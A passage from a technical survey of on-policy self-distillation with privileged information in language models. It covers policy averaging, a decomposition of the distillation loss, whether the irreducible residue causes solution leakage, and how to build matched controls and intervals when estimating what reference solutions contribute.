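The general result is called policy averaging. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that the best imitator chooses each action $a$ with the teacher's average probability, given everything the student can see, $z$:

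$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid z)=\mathbb E\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid z,X^*)\,\big|\,z\big].$$

The proof already assumes a student that can represent any rule based on $z$, so a larger student would do no better.

How much averaging hurts the student depends on the task. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and it can see only nearby squares. The teacher knows which end has the goal. The student doesn't, so it averages "always left" and "always right" and walks randomly until it sees an end. If each end is 10 squares away and the agent can see one square ahead, the student needs 91 steps on average, compared with 19 for an agent that picks a direction and turns back if necessary.

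Later training with rewards may not repair the damage. Weihs and colleagues also describe a task with several doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code, another gives 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher always opens the door that gives 2, whose position changes each time. With four doors, a student that imitates the teacher averages −2/3. The student also learns never to try entering a code, so reinforcement learning would start from a worse position than if it had never imitated the teacher.

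On-policy training does not remove the gap. If the student happens to look, both can see what the teacher's next choice depends on, so the student can copy that choice. But at the start the teacher gives looking a probability of zero, so training discourages it. For a language model, the equivalent of looking is checking a calculation or trying a second approach. Robert and Qader review several studies in which teachers that had read the solution gave lower probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often begin a reconsideration.

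### Splitting the distillation loss

The same averaging appears in the loss that OPSD minimises. At a given point in the student's attempt, let $p_r(v)$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$ when the privileged information is $r$. Let $\bar p(v)$ be the average of $p_r(v)$ over the values of $r$ that are possible given $z$, and let $s(v)$ be the student's probability. For any token,

$$\log\frac{p_r(v)}{s(v)}=\log\frac{p_r(v)}{\bar p(v)}+\log\frac{\bar p(v)}{s(v)} .$$

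Multiplying by $p_r(v)$, summing over tokens and averaging over $r$ turns the left side into the distillation loss. The last logarithm does not contain $r$, so averaging replaces $p_r$ with $\bar p$ in front of it. The result is

$$\mathbb E_r\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_r\,\|\,s)\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_r\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_r\,\|\,\bar p)\big]}_{I(Y;X^*\mid Z=z)}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,s)}_{\text{reducible}} .$$

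The reducible part is zero when the student matches the average teacher. The remaining part is the conditional mutual information between the teacher's output $Y$ and the privileged information. This part depends only on the teacher, so changing the student cannot reduce it.

Suppose $x^*$ is the result of a fair coin flip and the teacher writes it with certainty. The average teacher gives heads and tails 50% each, and the teacher's divergence from this average is $\ln(1/0.5)=\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, however the coin landed. (A nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms, and $\ln 2$ nats make one bit.) A student that gives heads a probability of 90% has an average loss of 1.20, of which 0.51 is reducible. The best possible student still has a loss of 0.69, so a training loss that levels off well above zero may mean that the student has nothing left to learn from this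 teacher.

The average teacher is also at least as uncertain as the individual teachers are on average. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, found results consistent with this when training the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The student's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, reached 0.70 under OPSD and 0.49 under their own variant, which trains mostly on attempts with correct final answers, where the solution changes the teacher's predictions less.

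The split is exact only for forward KL without a cap on each token's contribution. Hossain and colleagues show that a cap reverses the direct pressure on the tokens it affects, so the update lowers their raw scores even though the teacher gives them more probability than the student does. In their tests, a cap of 0.05 removed at least 94% of the positive part of the loss, so a real OPSD run may behave quite differently from the theory.

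The auditor also has to distinguish hidden information from information that is hard to compute. No student could infer a hidden coin flip. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem, so formally nothing is hidden, but a weak student may still be unable to produce it. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves that a student's limitations affect how closely it can approach the average teacher but do not change that target. A better student could therefore close the gap on the mathematics problem but not on the coin flip.

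### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

A student may not improve at all, even when its teacher scores highly. Feng and colleagues prove this with a task in which each response is a string of $T$ binary digits and a checker accepts only strings whose digits are all the same.

1. The student chooses every digit at random. Two of the $2^T$ possible strings are correct, so it succeeds with a probability of $2^{1-T}$. For ten digits this is about 0.2%.
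2. The teacher receives the student's completed attempt as privileged information. It reads the last digit of that attempt and writes the same digit at every position, so it always succeeds.
3. During distillation, the student sees only the digits before the current position. These reveal nothing about the last digit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1.
4. The average teacher therefore gives 0 and 1 a probability of 50% each at every position, exactly as the student already does. The reducible loss is zero, and training changes nothing.

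The student could have succeeded without the hidden digit by choosing its first digit at random and repeating it. As in the two-door case, the teacher's averaged behaviour did not show a strategy that worked without privileged information, although one was available to the student.

Feng and colleagues also show what does transfer. Let $Q(z,v)$ be the probability that the current student eventually succeeds if it writes token $v$ next and then continues as usual. The expected benefit of moving to the average teacher's choice at that point is

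$$\sum_v\big(\bar p(v)-s(v)\big)\,Q(z,v).$$

Suppose a student is equally likely to factor an equation or expand it, and succeeds 60% of the time after factoring and 40% after expanding. If the average teacher factors 70% of the time, the benefit of matching it is $0.2\times0.6-0.2\times0.4$, or four percentage points. An auditor can estimate these success rates, the values of $Q$, by letting the student finish many attempts from the same point. Because the formula covers a change at only one point, it predicts the direction of improvement more reliably than it predicts the final score.

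In experiments with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, giving the teacher the student's completed attempt raised the average score on three mathematics competitions by only 0.6 points over ordinary OPSD. Also training the teacher to find successful continuations close to the student's behaviour increased the improvement to 5.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 8.3.

### Whether the residue causes leakage

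Yang and colleagues argue that the irreducible part of the loss causes the leakage they observed in OPSD models, where a model appeals to a solution it cannot see. In their argument, this part, the mutual information, does not depend on the student's weights, so it has no effect on the expected gradient, and training on average moves the student towards $\bar p$. But each update uses particular solutions, and each solution $r$ adds a term that depends on $p_r-\bar p$. These terms average to zero, but their variance does not shrink as the student improves, so they dominate the updates late in training. They conclude that the accumulated effect makes the student encode links between problems and their solutions.

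They prove that the gradient splits, but the conclusion does not follow. Every model that learns from random samples receives this kind of noise. A model trained to predict fresh coin flips has a residue of $\ln 2$ on every flip, and its predictions fluctuate around 50% without predicting the coin any better. The student can lower its loss by encoding solutions only if the same problems recur with the same solutions.

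Training sets usually pair each problem with one solution. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but treat the solution as random because the student cannot derive it. Within such a dataset, however, each problem determines its solution, so the mutual information over the training set is zero, and a large enough student could eliminate the loss by memorising the pairs. On this reading, leakage is a form of overfitting to a finite sample. It should increase with repeated passes over the data and decrease if the teacher receives a different valid solution each time.

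Given the reported settings, it is uncertain whether memorised pairs explain the leakage. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues drew 256 problems per step from a set of 123,000. If they used the same settings when they measured leakage, the 100 steps covered about a fifth of the set and no problem came up twice. The average teacher, $\bar p$, is a simpler explanation. A teacher with a reference solution in its prompt may give some probability to the phrase "the reference solution" whatever that solution contains. If so, $\bar p$ would also give the phrase some probability, and a student would learn it even from unlimited data.

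Later papers have treated the mechanism as settled. *DemoPSD* (2026) repeats it as proven. *CEPO* (2026) treats it as confirmed because OPSD and a related method scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. But low scores could have other causes, such as the loss of self-checking, and OPSD scored above the untrained model on all five benchmarks in Yang and colleagues' own table.

*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on memorisation. It tests whether an attacker who already has a problem and its reference answer can tell if that pair was in the training set. The attacker samples eight attempts from the student and compares each token's probability with the highest probability from eight other models trained without the pair. Across 15 students in mathematics, medicine and programming, the attack's AUROC averaged 0.875. This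 is the chance that a randomly chosen training pair scores above a pair from outside the training set, and guessing would give 0.5.

The students did not just learn to recite the answers. For one mathematics student, an attack based on the probability of the reference answer scored only 0.516. Lu and colleagues also found traces after OPSD, though they were weaker than after training with a separate teacher.

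These results show that students retain traces of individual training pairs, but each pair includes both a problem and a reference answer, so the traces could come from practice on the problem alone. In one comparison, the attack scored 0.916 when the attacker put the reference answer in the student's prompt while sampling, and 0.880 without it.

An experiment could separate the two by random assignment. The developer would prepare two valid solutions to each training problem, using different methods, and give the teacher one at random. After training, a student that had memorised its pairs would favour the assigned method on the same problems. To test whether this preference is linked to leakage, the developer would vary the number of passes over the data and check whether appeals to an unseen solution rise and fall with it. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*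 (2026) uses a related design, with controls built from other problems to separate reference-dependent supervision from the rest.

Another test would be to limit each record's influence during training. Lu and colleagues did this by clipping each record's contribution to the gradient and adding noise, after which the attack did no better than chance on the mathematics student. The student's AIME score rose by 1.7 points, compared with 5.0 under ordinary training. If a student trained this way still referred to an unseen solution as often as one trained ordinarily, memorised pairs would be an unlikely cause.

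### People as teachers

People who write training answers also have information that the model lacks. An annotator may know which country a small town is in, or look it up, while the model receives only the question. If the model has no information about the town, then by the averaging argument it should learn to give a typical answer for such questions. The model may learn to guess because annotators who know the answer never write "I don't know", just as the teacher in the two-door case never looks.

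Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this concern in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They fine-tuned models on factual questions and varied the share of facts that the model did not already know. The models learned the unknown facts slowly, and their tendency to give false answers increased linearly as they learned them.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models begin making overconfident predictions about people they have never encountered as soon as they learn about the people in their training data. Fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged knowledge of the earlier ones, and mixing in old examples only partly prevented this. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when fine-tuned models are asked unfamiliar questions,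 their answers resemble those they saw for unfamiliar training examples, which fits the guessing hypothesis.

A model could give more false answers because it has learned to guess or because new facts interfere with old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before fine-tuning peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

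They then taught the model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model had no basis for the answers in either case, so if learned guessing caused the damage, both kinds of name should have caused about the same amount. With a million invented places, the realistic names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points, and the identifiers reduced it by at most 4. With 10,000 places and four degrees of resemblance to real names, the loss grew with the resemblance, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

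Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the original loss from about 15 points to 2 by penalising differences between the model's output probabilities and those of an earlier copy of the model. They call this self-distillation, but the earlier copy received no privileged information.

These results favour interference as the main cause of lost knowledge, but they leave open whether the model also learned to guess, because Kaplan and colleagues scored it on questions it had originally answered correctly. A model could keep all its old knowledge and still invent answers to questions it had never been able to answer. It might also guess only about names that look like random identifiers. A direct test would use questions about made-up places that never appeared in training, allow "I don't know" as an answer, and compare models trained on known facts with models trained on unknown ones.

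### The reconstruction rule

Robert and Qader propose, as a general rule, that privileged information helps a student only if the student can reconstruct it when in use, and otherwise harms the student. They base this rule on work in robotics, including that of Weihs and colleagues, and present it as an established result. From it they derive a ranking in which final answers are the riskiest kind of information and hints and feedback are safer. They are more cautious about this ranking, noting that the evidence only partly supports it.

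Some of that evidence does fit. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues that they cite, students scored 71.3 on C-Eval, a Chinese examination benchmark, when the teacher received step-by-step hints, 63.0 when it received nothing extra, and 59.5 when it received the final answer. But the experiment used a stronger model to teach a weaker one, so it does not test self-distillation.

This is too strong as a universal rule. In SVM+, the pathologist's report helps by indicating which images are hard, and the student never has to reconstruct the report. Robert and Qader themselves cite Vapnik and Vashist for the principle that privileged information should help a student learn rather than give it something to copy. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is another counterexample, because a grader with the answer key can improve a student that could not have written the key.

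The pattern across model sizes also fits the rule poorly. Hossain and colleagues cut off failed attempts at various points and let the model continue with or without the reference solution. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer in 77% of continuations with the solution and 37% without it. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67% and 50%. The smaller model therefore depended more on the solution, yet it gained more from OPSD: 3.05 points over the base model, compared with 1.98 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.14 for an 8-billion-parameter model. If information that the student cannot reconstruct were always harmful, the smallest model should have gained the least.

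This comparison covers one model family, mostly with single training runs. It also measures total gain, and the students might have achieved part of that gain without the solutions.

Being able to reconstruct the information is not enough either. In the two-door case, the student can find out everything the teacher knows for a penalty of 0.1, but it never learns to look by imitating the teacher. The rule also doesn't specify how much effort the student may spend on reconstruction. A capable enough student could derive a worked solution from the problem, but Robert and Qader class worked solutions as impossible to reconstruct.

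The rule is more useful as a question to test for each kind of privileged information and each student. Weihs and colleagues' training method includes a suitable test. It trains an auxiliary model to predict the teacher's actions from the student's input alone. The student imitates the teacher where these predictions are close and learns from rewards elsewhere. An auditor can train a similar predictor and check it on held-out problems. Where its predictions are accurate, the student can copy the teacher's behaviour. Where they are inaccurate, the auditor can sample the student's continuations to find out whether the average teacher's choice would still raise the student's chance of success.

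## Training matched models without the information

Theory can suggest how much the privileged information contributes, but measuring its contribution requires at least one more training run, for the matched control. Any difference between the two runs besides the privileged information also affects the estimate.

### A procedure for estimating the contribution

1. Fix the test before training: the problems, the prompt, the number of attempts at each problem, the length limit, and whether the model may think before it answers. Keep a separate set of development problems for choosing settings.
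2. List every route by which $x^*$ reaches the student, and decide which of them the control will close.
3. Train both versions from the same starting model, on the same problems, with the same settings and the same number of steps.
4. Repeat both runs with several random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order of the examples.
5. Test all the models without $x^*$, on the same problems and after the same number of training steps.
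6. Subtract the control's success rate from the trained model's on each problem, average the differences, and compute an interval.
7. If there are several comparisons, correct for their number.

If $u_i$ and $c_i$ are the shares of correct attempts at problem $i$ by the trained model and the control, averaged over seeds, the estimate from $m$ problems is

$$\widehat{\text{contribution}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m (u_i-c_i).$$

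### What each control rules out

A developer can remove the information in several ways, and each tests a different alternative explanation for the gain.

| Control | What the developer does | Explanation ruled out if the trained model still does better |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Gives the teacher only the problem | Distillation or extra practice produced the whole gain |
| Another example's information | Shuffles $x^*$ among the examples | Any text of the same kind would have helped as much |
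| Constant or random value | Replaces every $x^*$ with zeros, noise or one fixed text | The extra input helped whatever it contained |
| Wrong answer | Keeps the format but inserts another problem's answer | The format helped, and the answer's correctness did not matter |
| Equal compute | Gives the control the training time that the teacher also used | Longer training produced the gain |
| Equal architecture | Gives the control the same layers, including those that read $x^*$ | A different network produced the gain |
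| Equal stopping time | Compares the models at the same step | One model stopped at a luckier moment |

Any control should have the same compute, architecture and stopping time as the model trained with $x^*$, whatever the developer puts in place of $x^*$. A shuffled solution used as the replacement has the right length and style, but it may mislead the teacher. Beating the shuffled control therefore shows only that the right solution is better than a wrong one, not that it is better than none.

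### Seeds, paired intervals and many comparisons

The usual interval comes from a paired bootstrap. A program draws $m$ problems at random from the $m$ test problems, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average difference. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw uses the same problems for both models, so an unusually hard draw lowers both scores, and the effect largely cancels out of the difference.

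Pairing the two models' results by problem helps most when the same problems are hard for both models. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two versions' success counts on 90 competition problems had a correlation of 0.99. If each model's success rate varies across problems with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between their average success rates is about 6 points without pairing and 0.6 with it.

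This interval reflects the choice of test problems but not random variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model four times with complete reasoning traces, changing only the seed, and measured gains of 2.41, 3.06, 2.80 and 1.24 points. The 1.8-point spread exceeds the 1.30 points that polished solutions contributed in the same study. They therefore averaged over seeds before running the bootstrap, and also computed an interval from the seed averages alone. For the polished solutions, the second interval was 0.27 to 2.33 points, close to the bootstrap's 0.20 to 2.41.

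Testing several kinds of reference also makes a false positive more likely. If six kinds contribute nothing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is $1-0.95^6$, or about 26%. Holm's correction adjusts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less, and so on. In Zhang and colleagues' first training run, polished solutions beat the control with a p-value of 0.024, which the correction for six comparisons raised to 0.15.

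A contribution may be nonzero even if its interval includes zero. In the same set of comparisons, the final answer alone contributed 0.35 points, with an interval from −1.04 to 1.71. The auditor should report that a contribution of up to 1.7 points remains plausible.

### The original distillation experiments and their re-runs

Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested generalized distillation in four simulations, each with 50 ordinary features, 200 training examples and 10,000 test examples.

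| Privileged information | Student without it | Student after distillation | Model that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| Noise-free copies of the features | 68% | 70% | 90% |
| Values of the three relevant features | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| Relevant features that differ for each example | 55% | 56% | 96% |

The teacher, which kept the privileged information, was accurate in every case, but the student improved in only two. Giving the teacher noise-free features did not help the student, because the noise in the student's input was independent of the information the teacher had. The student also did not improve when the relevant features differed for each example, because its linear rule could not represent the task.

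Lopez-Paz and colleagues also reported gains on handwritten digits, photographs and the movements of a robot arm. The photograph experiment lacked a matched control. The student trained on 50,000 images labelled by the teacher, while the comparison model trained on 300. Distillation on those 300 images alone brought no gain. A matched control would have trained on the same 50,000 images, with labels from a teacher that saw only the noisy versions given to the student.

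Provodin and colleagues re-ran these experiments with more data and longer training. In the simulation with exact distances, the distilled student scored 95% at every training set size. Ordinary training scored 87% with 200 examples, 92% with 500, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000. In the simulation with the three relevant features, ordinary training needed 5,000 examples to match the distilled student.

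Provodin and colleagues argue that the method has little practical value because its benefit fades with more data, but faster learning would produce the same pattern. Label noise in the distance simulation limits any rule to about 95.5% accuracy, so a student that reaches 95% with 200 examples can improve very little, and ordinary training is bound to catch up. The privileged information replaced about 1,800 further examples. Their better objection is that nobody is likely to have such information in practice. An exact distance is a noise-free function of $x$, so about 50 examples would in principle be enough to find the boundary.

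The digit experiment failed for a different reason. The teacher saw images of 28 by 28 pixels and the student saw 7 by 7. The original comparison stopped after 50 passes over the data, and the distilled student's advantage disappeared when all the models trained for longer. The comparison also left out the teacher's 50 passes, so the distilled student had used twice as much training as the model it was compared with.

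In the robot-arm experiment, the gain came from a mistake in the code. The program divided the teacher's numerical predictions by the temperature, so a higher temperature pushed the student's targets towards zero. The student performed best when Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that always predicted zero.

Provodin and colleagues also tested TRAM, which Collier and colleagues published in 2022. TRAM trains a network with a shared body and two output branches, only one of which reads $x^*$. In the test task, an unreliable annotator supplies 30% of the labels at random, and $x^*$ marks which ones. TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network, and Collier and colleagues credited $x^*$ with explaining away the bad labels. Replacing $x^*$ with zeros gave the same performance, so the speed came from the architecture. With enough training, the ordinary network caught up, and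 both networks learned the average label, including the bad ones.

Finally, they trained all the methods on four real datasets, ten times each. The scores for shoppers and heart disease measure how well the model ranks cases, from 0 for chance to 100. The other scores are accuracies.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Generalized distillation | TRAM | Teacher that keeps $x^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
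| Online shoppers | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

Models that still had the privileged information when making predictions scored 1 to 10 points higher, but no student gained from it. The datasets are large, with about 90,000 asteroids, 260,000 heart-disease responses and 900,000 patients in the smoking data, and the theory of learning rates predicts little benefit at that size. For the asteroid and smoking data, Provodin and colleagues also created the privileged information by setting aside some ordinary features. The results are good evidence against these methods on large datasets, but weak evidence about small ones.

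### Six references with the same answer

To compare references for language models, Zhang and colleagues built AMPLE-MATH, a set of 5,319 mathematics problems, each with six references, or views. A problem's views all end with the same answer but present the reasoning differently, ranging from the bare answer to the complete reasoning trace of the model that first solved the problem. Another language model wrote the gist, key points and summary views from that trace, then checked them under a different prompt, so it may have missed its own errors.

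The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 1,536 problems and tested it on 384 others. During training, the student answered directly in at most 1,024 tokens, and the teacher scored its answers in thinking mode. With thinking allowed in the test, the base model scored 80.2%. The table gives gains over the base model in percentage points, on the 384 problems after 100 steps and on three mathematics competitions after 50 steps.

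| Information given to the teacher | Average length in tokens | Gain on test problems (95% interval) | Gain on competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.80 (0.20 to 3.47) | 4.07 |
| Wrong answer | 13 | 1.67 (0.07 to 3.32) | 4.14 |
| Answer only | 13 | 2.41 (0.86 to 3.99) | 3.73 |
| Gist | 76 | 2.15 (0.26 to 4.04) | 4.35 |
| Key points | 284 | 2.80 (0.72 to 4.88) | 3.61 |
| Clean solution | 526 | 3.10 (1.54 to 4.73) | 4.91 |
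| Summary | 841 | 2.54 (0.71 to 4.43) | 3.61 |
| Full trace | 4,916 | 2.38 (0.91 to 3.86) | 2.29 |

On the test problems, a teacher with no reference, or with the wrong answer, produced more than half of the largest gain. Longer references did not help more. On the competitions, the full trace lowered the student's score by 1.78 points relative to the control (interval for the difference: −3.43 to −0.21), but the difference was not significant after correction for two comparisons.

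The clean solution helped most on problems that the base model had failed in all four direct attempts. The gain on these problems was 7.03 points, of which the solution contributed 3.06. The study included these problems only if the model could solve them with a reference, so they may favour references more than an ordinary set of hard problems would.

In SmolLM3-3B, the estimate depended heavily on when training stopped. When students had to answer directly, the full trace's contribution changed from −10.63 points at step 50 to +13.15 at step 100, so an auditor who tested only one of these checkpoints would have got the sign wrong for the other. The control had deteriorated between the two checkpoints, and by step 100 it gave no final answer in 42% of its direct responses.

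A difference in stopping time also created a false gain. When Zhang and colleagues extended the training loss to cover more of each long response, the new version scored four points higher than the old one. They had chosen the step at which each version did best on development problems, which was step 25 for the new version and step 50 for the old. When they compared both at step 25, the advantage fell below one point.

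The way the student answered during training also mattered. Zhang and colleagues kept the references and the test the same but let the student think at length in its training attempts. This changed the average result across three views after 50 steps from a gain of 3.3 points to a loss of 4.3, a difference of 7.60 points (interval 5.95 to 9.31). SmolLM3-3B showed the same reversal with full traces, from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.2.

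The cause is uncertain because several things changed at once. The new attempts were much longer, and the loss still covered only their first 1,024 tokens, so the teacher supervised only the opening of most of them. The experiment also had no reference-free version with thinking students, so it cannot separate harm from the references from harm caused by this kind of training.

### Splitting one gain into its parts

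Zhang and colleagues also trained a control with polished solutions to other problems, so the gain from clean solutions can be split more finely. The scores below come from one training run per condition.

| Information given to the teacher | Score after 100 steps | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 80.21% | |
| None | 81.97% | +1.76 |
| Another problem's solution | 81.84% | −0.13 |
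| The right solution | 83.79% | +1.95 |

The total gain is 3.58 points. Distillation without any reference accounts for 1.76 points, and the reference contributes the remaining 1.82. Including a solution in the teacher's prompt helped only when it was the right one. The gain from having the right solution, rather than just any solution, has an interval from 0.20 to 3.78 points and remained significant after correction for the two comparisons of this type. Averaged over three seeds, the reference's share of the total gain was smaller, at 42% instead of 51%.

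### Solutions to other problems

In other experiments, unrelated solutions worked as well as the right ones, or better. Ichihara and colleagues gave the teacher a different problem with its solution, and said that the example was neither a solution nor a hint. The table shows their scores averaged over the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME and the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Qwen3 model | Base | Right solution | Another problem's solution |
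|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 36.9% | 40.5% | 41.2% |
| 4 billion | 18.7% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| 8 billion | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from a teacher in thinking mode and was tested in that mode. For the larger models, both teacher and student answered directly.

*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, by Shrestha and Tessier, reports the same pattern. When the teacher answered directly, models trained with unrelated solutions scored almost ten points higher on the same three competitions than models trained with the right ones, at all three model sizes. On science questions, the unrelated solutions had no such advantage at the two smaller sizes.

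They also compared the right solution with none, using a teacher in thinking mode. On the competitions, the solutions raised scores by about 6 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 12 at 4 billion, but lowered them by about 1 at 8 billion. On science questions, the smallest model did better without them. So a worked solution can make a large difference, and whether it helps or hurts can depend on the model's size or the subject.

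These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose students lost about two points when the teacher received another problem's solution. Labelling might explain part of the conflict, because Zhang and colleagues presented the unrelated text as a reference for the current problem, while Ichihara and colleagues said that it was not. But Shrestha and Tessier also presented it as a solution to the current problem, and their students did better with it. The teacher's mode fits the pattern more closely, since unrelated solutions were much better only when the teacher answered directly, and were about equal or slightly worse when it was thinking. Varying the label and the mode separately could settle the question.

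Ichihara and colleagues then tried to find out why an unrelated solution helped the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 23.2% on the 2024 AIME before training.

- One fixed algebra problem with its solution, repeated throughout training, raised the score to 35.8%.
- The same solution with an error that changed its answer gave 36.0%.
- A wordier correct version gave 33.9%.
- Physics problems with solutions gave 18.7%.
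- The sum 1 + 1 with its answer gave 5.2%, and the student's responses became about three times as long as with the algebra problem.

A constant text therefore did better than the right solutions, which gave 30.8%. Unlike a row of zeros, this constant is a worked solution and may prompt the teacher to reason in a particular style, so comparing against it measures only the effect of problem-specific information. To find out whether the prompt's style helped, an auditor needs several constants, including some that should be useless.

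Both studies trained each condition once. Because the results agree across model sizes, the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of a few points could be.

### Comparing answers, hints and critiques

The best kind of privileged information also varies between experiments. Shrestha and Tessier trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each of five kinds, on almost the same 5,000 problems, using a teacher that answered directly. They tested the students on the 2024 AIME.

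| Information given to the teacher | Score | Difference from the dataset's solution (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's solution | 61.1% | |
| Answer only | 66.7% | +5.6 (−1.4 to 12.8) |
| Abstract hint | 31.1% | −30.0 (−39.4 to −20.6) |
| Reasoning trace from the same model | 69.4% | +8.3 (3.3 to 13.9) |
| Reasoning trace from a larger model | 63.3% | +2.2 (−2.5 to 6.7) |

The hints named the main idea or theorem in a few bullet points without giving the answer, and they did far worse than the answer alone. Yu and colleagues found the opposite on C-Eval, but their step-by-step hints were closer to a worked solution. Because "hint" can mean either, an audit should describe what the teacher read instead of only calling it a hint.

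The effect of the same kind of information also depends on the model. Ichihara and colleagues found that the answer alone lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's 2024 AIME score from 23.2% to 18.7% when teacher and student both answered directly. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions and bare answers with three more abstract descriptions: a named strategy, a general framing and a problem category. The best choice varied with the task and the student's size, and the initial divergence between teacher and student did not predict it. An auditor therefore cannot pick the most useful reference by measuring how much each one changes the teacher.

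A critique is harder to control for because it depends on an earlier attempt. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) replace the reference solution with feedback from a separate 32-billion-parameter model, which identifies the step where an attempt went wrong and supplies a corrected continuation. If such a critique beats a dataset's solution, the reason could be its fit to the attempt or the skill of the model that wrote it. Two further controls would help separate these explanations: a full solution written by the same model, and that model's feedback on a different attempt at the same problem.

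### When the control itself misleads

A control without privileged information may still have a teacher with some other advantage. In the 1.7-billion-parameter experiment of Ichihara and colleagues, training with a teacher that saw only the problem raised the student's average competition score from 36.9% to 41.0%. Students reached 40.5% when training used the right solutions, so the estimated contribution of the solutions was −0.5 points. But the teacher was in thinking mode and the student was not, so the control student could learn from that difference. The estimate is correct for this training method, but solutions might still help if teacher and student worked in the same mode.

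Ichihara and colleagues removed the difference in mode by letting both the student and the teacher think. With the correct solutions, the student then scored 49.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 49.9% for the base model and 55.4% with the original mix of modes. The gain disappeared, but the student's training attempts had also changed, and the same change reversed the gains in AMPLE-MATH.

A control can also fail outright. With the 4-billion-parameter model, where teacher and student both answered directly, the control trained without the information fell from the base model's 23.2% to 1.2% on the 2024 AIME. Students with the right solutions scored 30.8%. The formula therefore gives a contribution of 29.6 points, but 22 of those points come from the control's decline and only 7.6 from improvement over the base model.

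That control should barely have changed, because its loss starts at zero when teacher and student share the same prompt and mode. Ichihara and colleagues do not explain the collapse. One possible cause is the cap on each token's contribution to the loss, which they set at one millionth for this model. Once rounding creates small differences between student and teacher, such a cap removes the terms that would correct those differences, and the remaining terms can make them larger. A run without the cap would test this.

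Settings that seem minor can matter as much as the information. Ichihara and colleagues moved the padding, the blank tokens that bring prompts to equal length, from the end of the prompts to the beginning. The 4-billion-parameter student's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 31.5% to 41.1% with unrelated solutions and fell from 30.8% to 27.8% with the right ones. Shrestha and Tessier tested students of the directly answering teacher with a penalty on repeated words, but tested the base model without it. Their comparison of right and unrelated solutions is fair because both groups of students had the penalty, but the students' gain over the base model combines the effects of the training and the penalty.

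Even a well-matched control measures only the end result. To find where the information was lost, an auditor must also measure the teacher and the training signal, as *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) does for OPSD. Before using a control's score, an auditor should compare it with the base model's. If the control scores far below the base model, the developer should find the cause and retrain the control before anyone reports how much the information contributed.

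## Finding where the information is lost between teacher and student

If a sound comparison shows that the solutions contributed little, the auditor still has to find out why. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) divide the path from solution to student into four stages and test each one, mainly on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

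1. Source: can the teacher use the solution?
2. Encoding: does the solution make the teacher's token probabilities, the student's targets, more useful?
3. Transmission: does the student learn from those targets?
4. Expression: does the student apply what it learned when it answers without help?

### Whether the teacher can use the solution

Qiu and Agarwal took 2,242 problems from the hardest level of a mathematics dataset and, for each of three models, kept those that the model had failed in all twelve attempts. This left 111 problems for the smallest model, 44 for the middle one and 35 for the largest. The teacher then made four new attempts at each problem under three conditions: with the problem alone, with a worked solution to another problem (a shuffled solution), and with the right solution.

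They also tested whether the teacher could recover from a mistake. For each model, they took 50 wrong attempts at other problems, cut each one off just after its first mathematical error, and had the teacher continue under the same three conditions. Two stronger language models graded all the answers.

| Test | Model size | Problem alone | Shuffled solution | Right solution |
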